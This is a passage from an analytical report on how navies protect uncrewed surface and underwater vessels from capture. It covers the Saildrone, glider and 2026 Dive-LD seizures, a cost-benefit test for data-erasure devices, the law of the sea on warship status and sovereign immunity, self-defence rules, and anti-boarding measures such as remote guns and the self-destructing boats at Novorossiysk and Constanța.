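The second statement came in October 2022, about six weeks after Iran seized the Saildrones. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US 5th Fleet in the Middle East, told reporters that "there will be no drone operating that has intrinsic value", according to Breaking Defense's *Keeping intrinsic value low key for future USV fleet*. The stronger word "worthless" is the reporter's paraphrase. The word also appears in an earlier remark by Saildrone's chief executive, Richard Jenkins, who said a thief was welcome to keep a Saildrone because "We've got hundreds of them." Defense Daily's *5th Fleet USVs Keep Unclassified Tech, ‘No Intrinsic Value’* reports that Cooper also said the craft kept very little data, all of it unclassified.

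Cooper was describing the craft in his own region, where he hoped to have about 100 by the following summer, only a fifth of them American-owned. When reporters asked what the Navy would do about drones carrying classified equipment, he said that his command would concentrate on commercial technology in the near term and that others in the Pentagon were working on the larger question. His principle works because it leaves out the hard case of a vessel that carries missiles, which cannot be free of intrinsic value.

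The Navy has not publicly settled that case since, and its more recent statements are about price. In January 2025 Rear Admiral William Daly, who oversaw its investment in uncrewed surface vessels, said the Navy needed one affordable, "non-exquisite" craft that several shipyards could build identically, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy admiral ‘skeptical’ of Large USV’s future amid congressional scrutiny* (2025). ("Exquisite" is Pentagon slang for advanced and very expensive.) In Navy testimony to the Senate in 2026, Gassler said the service would stop paying for prototypes of medium-sized uncrewed vessels and buy from competing manufacturers instead. A commercial hull probably contains fewer government secrets, but the weapons and data links the Navy adds to it are as sensitive as before.

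### The limits of cheapness

An attritable platform's hull needs no defence, because the owner has already accepted its loss. The idea is popular, and Eisenberg (2025) drew on it for the title of a Navy article, *Low-cost. Attritable. No Regrets*. The approach works best for craft like Saildrones and simple gliders.

The capture of a cheap craft can also still matter. Jenkins has hundreds of Saildrones, so the loss of one is unimportant as hardware, but any weakness a captor finds in it is probably present in all the others. Owners also send cheap craft to riskier places, so they should expect more captures. The payload may cost far more than the hull. Daly wanted his inexpensive common craft to be able to carry the missile magazine planned for the Navy's large uncrewed vessel. If an adversary captured a craft carrying that magazine, losing the missiles would matter much more than losing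 the hull.

### Making the platform harder to take

Designers can give a vessel high, smooth sides, few handholds and no obvious place to fasten a tow rope. This delays boarders on a large vessel but does little to protect a small craft, which a few people can lift. It also inconveniences the owner's crews, who need strong points to launch, recover and tow the craft. A captor with a crane can use the same points. A smooth hull can also endanger a swimmer in trouble, who cannot climb it.

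Platform B can outrun a fishing boat, but not necessarily a naval patrol boat, and it may have to leave its post to escape. A submersible can dive if it notices the approach in time and the water is deep enough, but it can't tell its owner what is happening while it is under water.

*Alarms and tracking.* An alarm tells the owner that someone has touched or moved the platform, and a tracker shows where it has gone. An owner who learns of a seizure at once has a chance to respond, as the Navy did when it followed the first Saildrone in 2022. A captor can defeat a tracker by jamming it, finding it or putting the craft inside a metal hold. Even a brief warning lets the owner cancel the platform's keys, which still protects information when nobody is close enough to save the craft.

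An escort can prevent a capture only if it is close enough, and able and willing to act. USNS Bowditch was nearby when China took the ship's glider, but it had a civilian crew and could only protest by radio. Constant escorts also remove much of the reason for sending an uncrewed platform, and an adversary that sees a warship circling an empty patch of sea may guess where to look for a submersible.

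*Non-explosive scuttling.* A platform can sink itself without explosives by letting in water. Explosives would be faster but could injure people nearby. Flooding takes time, during which a captor may close the openings, as the Americans did on U-505, or hold the craft up with a crane. Scuttling also achieves little in shallow water, and it is harmless only if nobody is inside. That is easy to ensure on platform A, which nobody can enter, but not on platform C, where boarders may be below deck when the flooding starts.

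### When the platform breaks down

Captors are more likely to take a drifting craft than a working one because it is far easier to capture, and the fault that left it adrift may also have disabled its defences. According to the American account, the Dive-LD had been "dead in the water" for more than a day. A power failure would also have disabled any erasure system that depended on the main battery. If only the radio had failed, the system might have worked but could not have received an order to erase.

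Nobody outside the two governments knows which it was. Arab News's *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026) quotes a joke from Iran's embassy in Ghana that the craft arrived "Fully intact. Still blinking like an idiot." The joke is a small and unreliable clue, but if a light was blinking, the craft had some power left.

Reliability was already a worry when the Navy began planning for these fleets. SDQuébec's *US Navy embraces robot ships* (2020) listed among the unanswered questions whether the ships could run alone for weeks on the open ocean and whether they could communicate despite enemy interference. A defence that requires a ship to keep running and stay in contact is least dependable on long, remote missions, where its owner would most want it.

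| Measure | What it needs during the capture | On a platform without power |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving data ashore | Nothing | Works |
| Encrypting recordings, with the reading key ashore | Nothing | Works |
| Erasing keys | Power, and an order, sensor or rule | Fails, unless the keys disappear with the power |
| Anti-tamper | Nothing for barriers, power for sensors | Barriers still delay the captor |
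| Hull that is hard to climb or tow | Nothing | Works, but only briefly |
| Evasion or diving | Propulsion and a warning | Fails |
| Alarm and tracking | Power and a radio link | Fails without a separate battery |
| Escort | People nearby who know where it is | Works if they can find it |
| Non-explosive scuttling | Usually power | Usually fails |
| Attritable design | Nothing | Works |

Designers can reverse some of these failures, but doing so has drawbacks. A platform can hold its keys in memory that loses its contents without power, so that a dead battery erases them. But a momentary electrical fault also erases them, leaving a working craft unable to communicate with its owner.

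Scuttling involves a similar choice. Designers often make submersibles float to the surface after a fault so that the owner can collect them, which also helps anyone else who is looking. They could make the craft sink instead. Suppose the owner would normally recover nine drifting craft for every one that a captor found. Sinking all ten would keep one from the captor, but the owner would lose the other nine, worth $22.5 million at the Dive-LD's price. A craft should therefore float unless it carries something exceptional.

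### Is an erasure device worth fitting?

An owner can compare the harm that an erasure device prevents in an average year with what it costs. The device is worth fitting if

q × e × V > c + a × H

Here q is the yearly chance that someone captures the platform, e is the chance that the device works when that happens, and V is the harm the captor could do with the information the device would erase. On the other side, c is the device's yearly cost, a is the yearly chance that it goes off by accident, and H is the damage if it does.

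Suppose, for illustration, that q is 4 per cent, e is 0.8, c is $50,000, a is 1 per cent and H is $2.5 million. The device and its accidents then cost $50,000 + $25,000 = $75,000 a year. The left side is 0.04 × 0.8 × V, or 0.032 × V. The device is therefore worth its cost if a captor could use the information to do more than about $2.3 million of harm ($75,000 ÷ 0.032).

The price of the platform does not appear on the left side, because the captor has the hull whether or not the erasure works, and can still put it on television, measure it and take it apart. An expensive hull is therefore no reason to fit an erasure device. It can be a reason against one, because H rises if an accidental erasure causes the loss of the craft. The figure of $2.5 million assumes that something like a Dive-LD would be lost this way. If a wiped craft could still surface and call for help, H might be only $250,000,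 and the threshold would fall to about $1.6 million.

The value of e is easy to get wrong because a manufacturer will naturally test the device on a working platform, whereas e should be its success rate in actual captures. Suppose the device works 95 per cent of the time on a working platform and 20 per cent of the time on a broken one, and that 60 per cent of captured platforms had broken down first. Then e is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the threshold rises from $2.3 million to $3.75 million.

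A yearly capture rate of 4 per cent is also high for peacetime. The US Navy's oceanographic office has about 130 survey craft and would lose about five a year at that rate, but far fewer captures are on public record. For craft in the Strait of Hormuz during a war, 4 per cent may be too low.

The next table applies the test to the three example platforms. All the inputs are guesses, chosen to reflect peacetime survey work for A, frequent contact with strangers for B, and a rare but very damaging capture for C.

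| | A: survey submersible | B: patrol boat with a gun | C: missile-carrying vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of capture (q) | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Effectiveness (e) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yearly cost (c) | $50,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Yearly chance of accident (a) | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Damage from accident (H) | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Device pays if V exceeds | $30 million | $750,000 | $187.5 million |

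Platform A fails the test in peacetime because its unclassified measurements are not worth $30 million to anyone, and the owner can protect them by keeping the decryption key ashore. In a war zone, with q at 4 per cent, the threshold would be $3.75 million. Platform A might exceed that if it carried radio keys shared with other craft, but giving it its own keys would be cheaper than fitting a device to destroy shared ones.

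Platform B probably passes, because its patrol routine, alerting software and keys could plausibly do $750,000 of harm if captured, and its operator is usually in contact and can order the erasure. This result depends on strangers seldom setting off the device, a condition that is hard to meet in a busy harbour. If accidents happened every other year, the threshold would be $3.75 million.

Platform C passes if its keys and software could expose the fleet, since $187.5 million is small compared with the cost of a few warships. But V must exclude the missiles, because erasing memory does not remove a warhead or hide how a missile is built. The missiles need their own anti-tamper protection, and perhaps locks that reject a captor's commands.

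An accidental erasure on C could also lead to its capture. If the vessel lost its navigation software along with its secrets, it would drift, with live missiles aboard, until somebody reached it. The device should therefore erase the keys and the targeting software but leave the vessel able to steer home.

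## What the law allows the captor and the owner

An owner can erase its platform's cryptographic keys without anyone's permission. But a captor needs a legal ground to take another state's craft, and the owner needs one to use force to prevent the capture. In both cases, the most important fact is whether the two states are at war. The platform's legal status matters less, although lawyers have argued about it more.

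### Ship, warship, weapon or equipment

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) gives ships the right to sail the high seas freely and to pass through other states' territorial waters, which generally extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. The United States never joined the treaty but treats most of it as customary law, meaning rules that states follow consistently because they believe they are legally obliged to.

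UNCLOS does not define a ship, but it requires every ship to have a master, qualified officers and a suitable crew, which suggests that its drafters had crewed ships in mind. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (Schmitt and Goddard, 2017) compares definitions from several other treaties, which conflict. A 1973 pollution treaty covers "a vessel of any type whatsoever", including submersibles, while the collision regulations cover only craft that can serve as transport on water, which would leave out most survey craft. Schmitt and Goddard attribute the differences to the treaties' different purposes, and they thought it too early to say whether UNCLOS covers uncrewed craft. James Kraska and Raul Pedrozo had already taken the opposite view on the website Lawfare the day after China seized the American glider in 2016, arguing that the seizure violated the law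 of the sea.

Several governments treat uncrewed craft as ships. According to Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, Britain registered 23 of them as vessels in 2021 alone, and New Zealand registers them with exemptions from its crewing rules. A Canadian court decided in 2002 that a craft with nobody aboard could be a vessel. Australia and the United States call them ships or vessels in at least some circumstances. Fletcher and colleagues judge that this is not yet enough agreement to create a customary rule, and they are probably right, since these five countries are close intelligence allies. China and Iran, which have taken American craft, are not bound by what the five agree.

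An owner who calls its craft a ship also accepts a ship's duties, such as keeping a look-out and helping people in distress. The American position is that having no crew does not remove the duty to help. That duty can conflict with anti-boarding measures, which may repel a swimmer in distress who tries to climb aboard.

#### The argument over warships

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries external marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

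An uncrewed vessel can easily belong to a navy and bear the right marks, but whether it can meet the officer and crew criteria for a warship is disputed. Schmitt and Goddard read the criteria plainly and thought that remote control would stretch the idea of command, and that a vessel with nobody aboard has no crew in the ordinary sense. They concluded that, as things stood in 2017, uncrewed craft could not be warships even if they were ships, though they expected that the criteria might soften.

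American doctrine, by contrast, now allows a warship's commanding officer and crew to be remote rather than physically on board. This rule is in the 2022 edition of *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, the legal manual shared by the U.S. Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard. *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), by Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo for the Lieber Institute, explains that the Chief of Naval Operations decides which uncrewed vessels become warships. Parmley and Pedrozo both work at the US Naval War College, which revised the Handbook.

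The Newport Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare first published in 2023, also concludes that states may commission uncrewed warships with sovereign immunity, navigational rights and the right to carry out strikes, according to Defense One (2023).

The best argument for this reading is historical, and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, sets it out in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. Governments used to license private shipowners, called privateers, to attack enemy shipping, and these often hired criminals. States abolished the practice in the Paris Declaration of 1856 and addressed the same concern in a 1907 convention and later in UNCLOS. On his account, the crew requirement is meant to keep naval warfare in the hands of people under military discipline, wherever they are.

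This argument is persuasive for platform B, the patrol boat. If its operator is a sailor answering to a commissioned officer, the rule's purpose is met. The argument is less persuasive for platform C, which may sail for weeks without commands. If the people who planned its mission and set its limits count as its crew, then a torpedo also has a crew, yet nobody considers a torpedo a warship.

Not everyone accepts the American reading. Heintschel von Heinegg reports "considerable opposition" to uncrewed warships among the experts updating the San Remo Manual, an influential 1994 guide to the law of war at sea. He declines to guess at their reasons, and he has left the group himself. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from the Chinese think tank SCSPI, calls the Handbook's treatment of maritime drones the most egregious example of American attempts to make international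 law without other countries.

A Chinese think tank has an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint about method has some merit. The Naval War College revised the Handbook and also publishes the Newport Manual, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The abstract of *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition* presents the work purely as a restatement of existing law. On this point, however, the experts are divided, so the manual is closer to a proposal. The second edition made no major changes, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).

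Warship status matters mainly in war, because only warships may exercise belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy and stopping, searching and capturing merchant ships. A craft that is not a warship can still take part in the fighting as a weapon. Schmitt and Goddard compare armed uncrewed craft to torpedoes and missiles, which a warship may launch whether or not they count as ships. The comparison fits a small boat that a destroyer sends out and controls, but it fits platform C badly because that craft operates far from any other ship. The dispute over Article 29 therefore matters most for the largest and most heavily armed vessels. Platform A carries no weapon and is simply military equipment.

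### Immunity without warship status

Sovereign immunity protects a state's ships and property from interference by other states. A foreign official may not arrest, search or inspect an immune vessel without permission. Under UNCLOS, warships have this protection in peacetime, and other government ships on non-commercial service have practically the same.

If a survey submersible is not a ship, its owner has to rely on the general rule that protects state property. The Commander's Handbook does so, claiming immunity for everything the government owns, "wherever located", and for all uncrewed craft that a state owns or operates for non-commercial purposes. A German naval manual of 2002 made a narrower claim, that an uncrewed craft is immune if an immune ship controls it.

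The two positions lead to the same result for the 2016 glider, which was working from the government ship USNS Bowditch. They could differ for a Saildrone launched from a beach and controlled from an office ashore, because the German formula does not cover it. Schmitt and Goddard think the American position is sound so long as the craft belongs to the state and does only government work. They also call the immunity of state property "well-established, if poorly understood", and cite the UN's International Law Commission, which found a grey area around the principle's core. The principle is firm enough for a navy's own submersible, but less so for a craft that a contractor owns and operates, or one that also collects data for paying customers.

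Fletcher and colleagues worry that an adversary could deny that uncrewed craft are ships, claim that UNCLOS therefore does not apply, and seize them. That would be a good argument against the craft's navigational rights but a poor one against their immunity, because a captor may not seize a foreign navy's other property, such as a lorry, either.

| | A: survey submersible | B: patrol boat with a gun | C: missile-carrying vessel |
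|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a ship? | Doubtful | Arguable | Probably, if its state registers it |
| Can it be a warship? | Very doubtful, and little need | Disputed; better case while sailors control it | Disputed; harder case when it sails without commands |
| Is it a weapon system? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it immune in peacetime? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States recognises the same immunity for other states' equivalent vessels, so an American coastguard crew that finds a Chinese naval glider should not open it either.

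### Removing a craft from territorial waters

Ships have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters, which means crossing them without harming the coastal state's peace or security. They may not carry out surveys or gather intelligence during passage, and submersibles must travel on the surface. If platform A surveyed the seabed while submerged in these waters, it would break both rules. If platform A is not a ship, it may have no right of innocent passage.

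A craft that breaks these rules keeps its immunity. According to the Commander's Handbook, a coastal state can respond to a warship that ignores its regulations only by complaining through diplomats or ordering the ship to leave at once. UNCLOS mentions the order to leave only for warships, but Schmitt and Goddard find it hard to imagine what further action a state could take against other government vessels.

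An order to leave has no effect if an uncrewed craft is submerged and cannot receive it, or has broken down and cannot obey it. The law is unsettled on whether the coastal state may then tow the craft away. The most defensible course would be to tell the owner, move the craft out of territorial waters and hand it over. That would end the intrusion without treating the craft as a prize. Opening the hull and copying the memory would be a search, which immunity forbids.

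Further out, the coastal state has less authority. In its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, it controls fishing, seabed resources and scientific research. Fletcher and colleagues explain that the United States regards military intelligence gathering in the zone as lawful, while China argues that intrusive surveillance there conflicts with the treaty's requirement to use the sea for peaceful purposes. Even if China were right, the proper response to such surveillance by an immune craft would be a protest. China also could not have relied on this argument for the glider, which was in waters off the Philippines.

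### Salvage and hazards to shipping

Salvage means rescuing a vessel or its cargo from danger at sea. The rescuer can usually claim a reward but does not become the owner. The 1989 International Convention on Salvage also does not apply to state vessels with sovereign immunity unless the state that owns them decides otherwise. A foreign navy therefore cannot gain ownership of a drifting submersible by claiming salvage.

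An uncrewed boat is meant to be empty, so the lack of a crew does not show that its owner has abandoned it, though a finder might honestly think so. The Commander's Handbook states that a sunken military craft remains the property of its state until the state formally gives up title, unless an enemy captured the craft before it sank. A craft still afloat presumably has the same protection. Owners can help honest finders by marking the hull with their name and contact details, though there may be good reasons not to mark a stealthy craft.

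A captor has a stronger argument if it claims that the craft was a hazard. A three-ton submersible drifting at night in a shipping lane could damage a small boat, and somebody should move it. Fletcher and colleagues accept that a craft that has lost contact or broken down can become a navigational hazard, though probably no more so than a crewed vessel with the same fault. The danger justifies moving the craft as far as safety requires, but not keeping it from an owner who asks for it.

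China said it took the glider in 2016 to protect passing ships from an unidentified object. That might explain why its sailors lifted the glider out of the water, if they really did not know what it was, but not why China kept it for five days. The hazard was over once the glider was on deck, and its owner was known once the Bowditch had asked for it back. The Pentagon called it "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and demanded its immediate return. Its status as a vessel was contestable, but the demand was just as valid if the glider was merely American property.

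*The 2022 Saildrones.* Iranian state television said that the navy had found Saildrones abandoned in a shipping route and had taken two of them to prevent an accident. A collision with a surface craft is at least possible, but if Iran had a real concern about safety, it could have asked the US Navy to move its drones. Safety also doesn't explain why Iran kept the two overnight, or why the ship in the Gulf kept towing the first Saildrone after its crew knew whose it was.

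Both governments claimed a right to make shipping safer but no general right to keep foreign naval drones, and both returned the craft. This is modest evidence that they recognised some limit, though they may simply have wanted to end an argument.

### Why war changes the answer

In an armed conflict between states, sovereign immunity does not protect a military craft from the enemy. As Schmitt and Goddard explain, each side may attack the other's uncrewed craft as military targets or seize them as booty of war. The captor gains ownership of captured military equipment at once, without a court hearing. It has no duty to return the craft and may take it apart.

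Craft that belong to neutral states keep their immunity, and the warring states may not carry out hostile acts in neutral territorial waters. Craft doing purely scientific, non-military work are also exempt from capture. An American naval submersible mapping a war zone would not qualify for this exemption, even if it took the same temperature and salinity measurements as an oceanographer would.

#### When a war begins

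Lawyers disagree about how much fighting it takes to start an armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that any dispute between states that brings in their armed forces is enough, however short it is and however few people die. Schmitt and Goddard adopt this view and add that hostilities between two uncrewed craft would also count.

The Newport Manual is more cautious. According to Heintschel von Heinegg, it notes that some states recognise an armed conflict only when fighting reaches a certain intensity and duration, and that isolated incidents at sea might not start one even if they cause casualties.

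The cautious view suits uncrewed craft better. If a clash over a glider started an armed conflict, each side could lawfully attack the other's warships on sight, which neither Washington nor Beijing can have wanted in 2016. The low threshold is meant to protect prisoners and the wounded from the first shot onward, and an incident with nobody aboard may produce neither. But no court has settled whether a seizure of this kind starts an armed conflict.

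#### The Dive-LD

Iran had a much stronger legal position in September 2026 than in 2022, because the two countries had been at war since February. A pause in fighting does not by itself end an armed conflict, so Iran could treat the Dive-LD as enemy military equipment and keep it even if there was a lull in September.

On that basis, it makes no difference whether Iranian forces trapped the submersible or found it drifting, because an enemy craft is a lawful prize whether or not it works. It also doesn't matter who started the war, because the rules on capture apply equally to both sides.

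The IRGC said only that it had taken the craft at the entrance to the strait, part of which lies in Omani waters. If it took the craft in those waters and Oman was neutral, Iran may have violated Omani neutrality, and Oman would have the main grievance.

The American response fits this analysis. In the statement that Ali and colleagues quote, the Pentagon did not accuse Iran of breaking the law, whereas in 2016 it made a legal complaint within a day. The lack of an accusation is only weak evidence of a legal judgement, since officials may just have wanted to play down an embarrassment.

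### When the owner may use force

In war, the owner may attack enemy forces that are taking its craft, as the Americans did when they protected a Saildrone in September 2026. It does not need to show that each seizure is an armed attack, but it must still aim only at military targets, take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians. A fishing crew does not become a target by hauling in a drifting submersible, though a boat that collects such craft for the enemy's navy might.

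Legal manuals disagree about whether the limits of self-defence apply throughout a war. The 1994 San Remo Manual held that they do, so a warring state could use only as much force as its defence required, even against lawful targets. The Newport Manual rejects this, and Heintschel von Heinegg expects the rule to disappear from the updated San Remo Manual.

#### Whether a seizure is an armed attack

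In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled in a case between Nicaragua and the United States that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States disagrees, and Parmley and Pedrozo note in the Lieber Institute article that the Handbook treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

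Under the court's test, lifting a glider out of the water is almost certainly not an armed attack. Nobody fired a shot or was in danger, and the glider was cheap. Under the American test, it is still unclear whether the Chinese sailors used force at all. They committed a wrong against the United States, but taking an unattended object by hand looks more like theft than violence. Towing a Saildrone is similar. Firing on a craft to stop it, or ramming it, would be a clearer use of force.

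The case for self-defence is stronger for platform C. In its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the same court did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel could justify self-defence. Armed men storming a major warship might therefore justify it too, even though the ship has no crew. No court has decided such a case, and a judge might well give weight to the absence of a crew.

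If the seizure is not an armed attack, the owner still has peaceful remedies. It can protest, demand compensation or impose economic penalties. It can also go to the International Court of Justice, but only if the captor has agreed to the court's jurisdiction. These remedies are slow, and they don't stop the captor from reading the craft's memory in the meantime.

#### Unit self-defence with nobody aboard

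Naval officers seldom have time to ask whether an incident meets the Charter's test. They rely on unit self-defence, a commander's right and duty to protect their own unit and friendly units nearby. Under the Commander's Handbook, an American commander may respond to a hostile act or to hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces, or against people or property that the government has designated for protection. Hostile intent is an imminent threat of such force.

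Hostile acts include force that directly impedes the mission of American forces. An American commander could apply this broad definition to people who violently seize a survey craft, even if no sailor is in danger. But the Handbook's general rules on self-defence refer to commanders, units and forces, and leave unclear whether an uncrewed craft on its own is a unit. If the Navy has commissioned the vessel as a warship with a remote crew, its commander can fairly call it their unit. An unarmed glider is more naturally the unit's property, and the case for defending it with force depends on how the government has classified that property.

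Either description stretches the ordinary meaning of self-defence. When boarders attack a crewed ship, the crew may shoot to save their own lives. A remote operator hundreds of miles away is in no danger, so the justification for using force has to be the threat to the mission, the equipment or other people. Other governments need not accept the broad American definition of self-defence, and a captor's government is unlikely to.

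People near the craft keep their usual right of self-defence. If a captor's boat threatens a ship that has come to recover a submersible, the ship's commander may defend the ship and its crew. An escort can therefore turn a dispute over property into a case of self-defence, which is both an advantage and a legal risk.

#### Necessity and proportionality

Force in self-defence must be necessary, which under the Commander's Handbook means that there is no other effective way to counter the threat. The peacetime record makes this hard to show, because the United States recovered the glider and all three Saildrones without force. An owner who had shot the Iranian sailors in the first hour would have had trouble explaining why it could not wait until the fourth hour. Necessity is easier to show if the captor is about to reach secrets that the owner cannot erase, although the owner would then have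 to explain why it had not fitted an erasure device.

Force must also be proportionate. Under the Handbook's definition, the nature, intensity, scope and duration of the force may not exceed what a decisive response requires. This test compares the force with what is needed to end the threat, not the boarders' lives with the price of the craft. If shooting were the only way to stop a seizure, this definition alone might permit shooting people over a cheap glider. The main legal obstacles would be necessity and doubt about whether the seizure was a hostile act. Governments can set tighter limits through their rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force.

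American rules on the use of force are tighter at home than abroad. Abroad, units should warn a threatening force if time and circumstances permit, and may then use all necessary and proportionate means. Within American territory and territorial waters, the rules normally allow force only as a last resort, and deadly force only when lesser means have failed or would be unreasonable. They also restrict warning shots. The operator of platform B might therefore have less freedom to fire in an American harbour than in the Gulf, against people doing the same thing. This difference makes sense because people who approach a patrol boat in a home port are far more likely to be civilians than foreign commandos.

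The case for force is strongest while the seizure is happening. The Handbook allows pursuit of attackers who continue to commit hostile acts or show hostile intent, but it is unclear whether keeping a stolen craft on deck counts as a continuing hostile act. A raid to recover the craft a week later would look much more like unlawful retaliation than self-defence.

The owner of Platform C again has the strongest case, because the platform carries missiles. If boarders are about to gain control of weapons that could hit nearby ships, the owner can invoke the defence of the people on those ships. The threat still has to be imminent. Boarders who have only climbed onto the deck cannot launch anything, and if the missiles are locked, the owner may have hours to use other means.

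Under the Handbook, whether a threat is imminent depends on all the facts that American forces know at the time. An operator with a working camera can judge this, though imperfectly. If a built-in device injures whoever opens a hatch, its designers made that judgment months or years earlier, without knowing who the boarders would be or whether anyone would warn them.

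## Defences that can injure the people who board

Defences that can hurt boarders range from a loud siren to a charge that kills everyone nearby. The danger depends on both the power of the defence and what triggers it. An operator watching through a camera can choose not to trigger the defence when a fishing crew comes alongside, but a device triggered by touch will go off whether a fisherman or a commando touches it.

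| Defence | What sets it off | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning by voice, siren or light | An operator, or software that detects an approach | Almost nobody |
| Less-lethal deterrent, such as painful sound or dazzling light | An operator or software | Anyone within range, especially people who could fall into the water |
| Remotely operated gun | An operator, perhaps with help from target-recognition software | The people approaching and anyone behind them |
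| Explosive self-destruct | An operator's command, a timer or a rule in software | Anyone aboard or nearby, including rescuers |
| Boarder-triggered device | The person who touches, opens or moves the platform | Whoever that person is, and anyone close by |

### Warnings and less-lethal deterrents

A recorded message or a searchlight will turn away people who are just curious or lost, probably the majority of those who approach platform B in a harbour. A naval boarding party will ignore the warning, but it still helps the operator, because people who keep coming after a clear warning in their own language are less likely to be there by mistake. On platform A, a warning would usually be a bad idea because it would reveal the submersible's position.

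Less-lethal weapons are meant to drive people off or disable them with little risk of killing them. For more than a decade, the US Navy has considered putting them on uncrewed boats. DefenceTalk's *Navy Equips Unmanned Boats with Non-Lethal Weapons* (2012) describes a fleet experiment off Fort Eustis, Virginia, on their use in maritime security and in protecting American forces. The Navy has also asked small companies for lighter, longer-range less-lethal payloads that uncrewed surface and underwater vehicles could use against people and equipment, according to Navy SBIR's *Non-Lethal Payloads for Long-range Intermediate Force Capabilities*. This request is evidence that the Navy wants such equipment, but not that any vessel carries it.

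These weapons are less safe at sea than on land, because somebody dazzled while climbing a wet hull may fall in and drown. Sound loud enough to repel people can also damage their hearing. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for law enforcement. An owner might therefore be allowed to use tear gas on smugglers but not on enemy sailors, even though shooting those sailors could be lawful.

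### Remotely operated guns

Some uncrewed boats in service carry guns. In October 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine displayed new versions of its Sea Baby, a remotely controlled boat about six metres long. One version has a stabilised machine gun with automatic target capture and recognition, according to the agency's *SSU demonstrates new generation of legendary Sea Baby maritime drones*. RBC-Ukraine's *Drone that changed naval warfare* (2025) describes it as a 14.5 mm gun with a range of more than a kilometre. The operators sit at screens in a van that can be almost anywhere.

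The Sea Baby's gun can hit a patrol boat, so it can also hit the people aboard as they come to seize the Sea Baby. This makes it an anti-boarding weapon, although the SBU presented it as a way to attack the enemy rather than to repel boarders.

*First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports as a milestone Ukraine's claim, made in September 2026, that one drone boat had destroyed another with machine-gun fire. If the claim is true, a machine gun on a drone boat can destroy a small craft at sea. The incident is weak evidence about defence against boarders, because the target was uncrewed and the operator did not have to judge anyone's intentions. The headline of Cawley (2026), *First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine*, calls both boats autonomous, but it also credits a "remote weapon turret", so it is not evidence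 that software chose the target.

A gun is most useful against boarders while they are still some way off, when the operator knows least about them. Once they are alongside, the gun may be unable to point at them, and its shots could damage the boat. The operator of platform B therefore has to decide whether to fire while the evidence is still poor, or accept that the gun will probably not prevent the boarding.

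### Explosive self-destruct

At the same October 2025 display, SBU Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych said the new Sea Babies had "multilayered self-destruct systems to prevent capture" (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025, *Ukraine reveals ‘sea baby’ drones that could change the war with Russia*). According to RBC-Ukraine, the systems are meant to stop the enemy from studying a lost boat. Both reports come from one presentation by the SBU, which operates the boats. Neither explains what "multilayered" means, who or what sets the systems off, or how often they have worked.

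The claim is probably true, though, because other Ukrainian boats have certainly destroyed themselves. An attack boat is also an obvious candidate for self-destruct, since it already carries a large warhead. On an unarmed survey craft like platform A, an explosive charge would create a new danger to finders and to the owner's crews.

The deadliest reported case is from Novorossiysk, a Russian naval base on the Black Sea. Pohorilov (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence naval drone kills five Russian divers trying to lift it*, relays a statement by Ukraine's military intelligence service that Russian jamming cut a drone boat off from its control station and the boat drifted in the bay. According to the statement, Russian commanders sent five elite divers to raise the boat for examination, and it exploded as they handled it, killing all five. UNITED24 Media's *Elite Russian Divers Try to Capture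 Ukrainian Drone* identifies the boat as a Magura V5 but relies on the same statement, so it does not independently confirm the deaths.

The statement also does not give the cause of the explosion. If the boat really had lost contact, an operator probably did not set it off, unless the link came back. A timer could have run out, or the divers could have triggered a device meant for them or disturbed a damaged warhead. The law treats these possibilities differently.

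#### The explosion at Constanța

A boat that destroyed itself in the Romanian port of Constanța on 5 June 2026 is much better documented, because Romania was not at war and its government published a timeline. According to Agerpres' *MApN* (2026), Ukraine told Romania that on the afternoon of 4 June it had lost contact with four Sargan-3000 boats near Sevastopol, about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast, most likely because of Russian electronic warfare. The boats were due to blow themselves up the next day, and without a link the Ukrainians could not cancel this.

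At 06:20 on 5 June the Romanian navy learned of an object floating near Berth 78 in the port of Constanta. It was one of four drone boats, and it had caught in a pollution-control boom beside a pier for rescue vessels, opposite a grain terminal and a liquid bulk terminal, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026). At 09:54 Ukraine told the navy when the boats were due to explode. The Romanians cleared the area, and the boat in the boom blew up at 10:27. The other three exploded at sea, one of them just outside the port.

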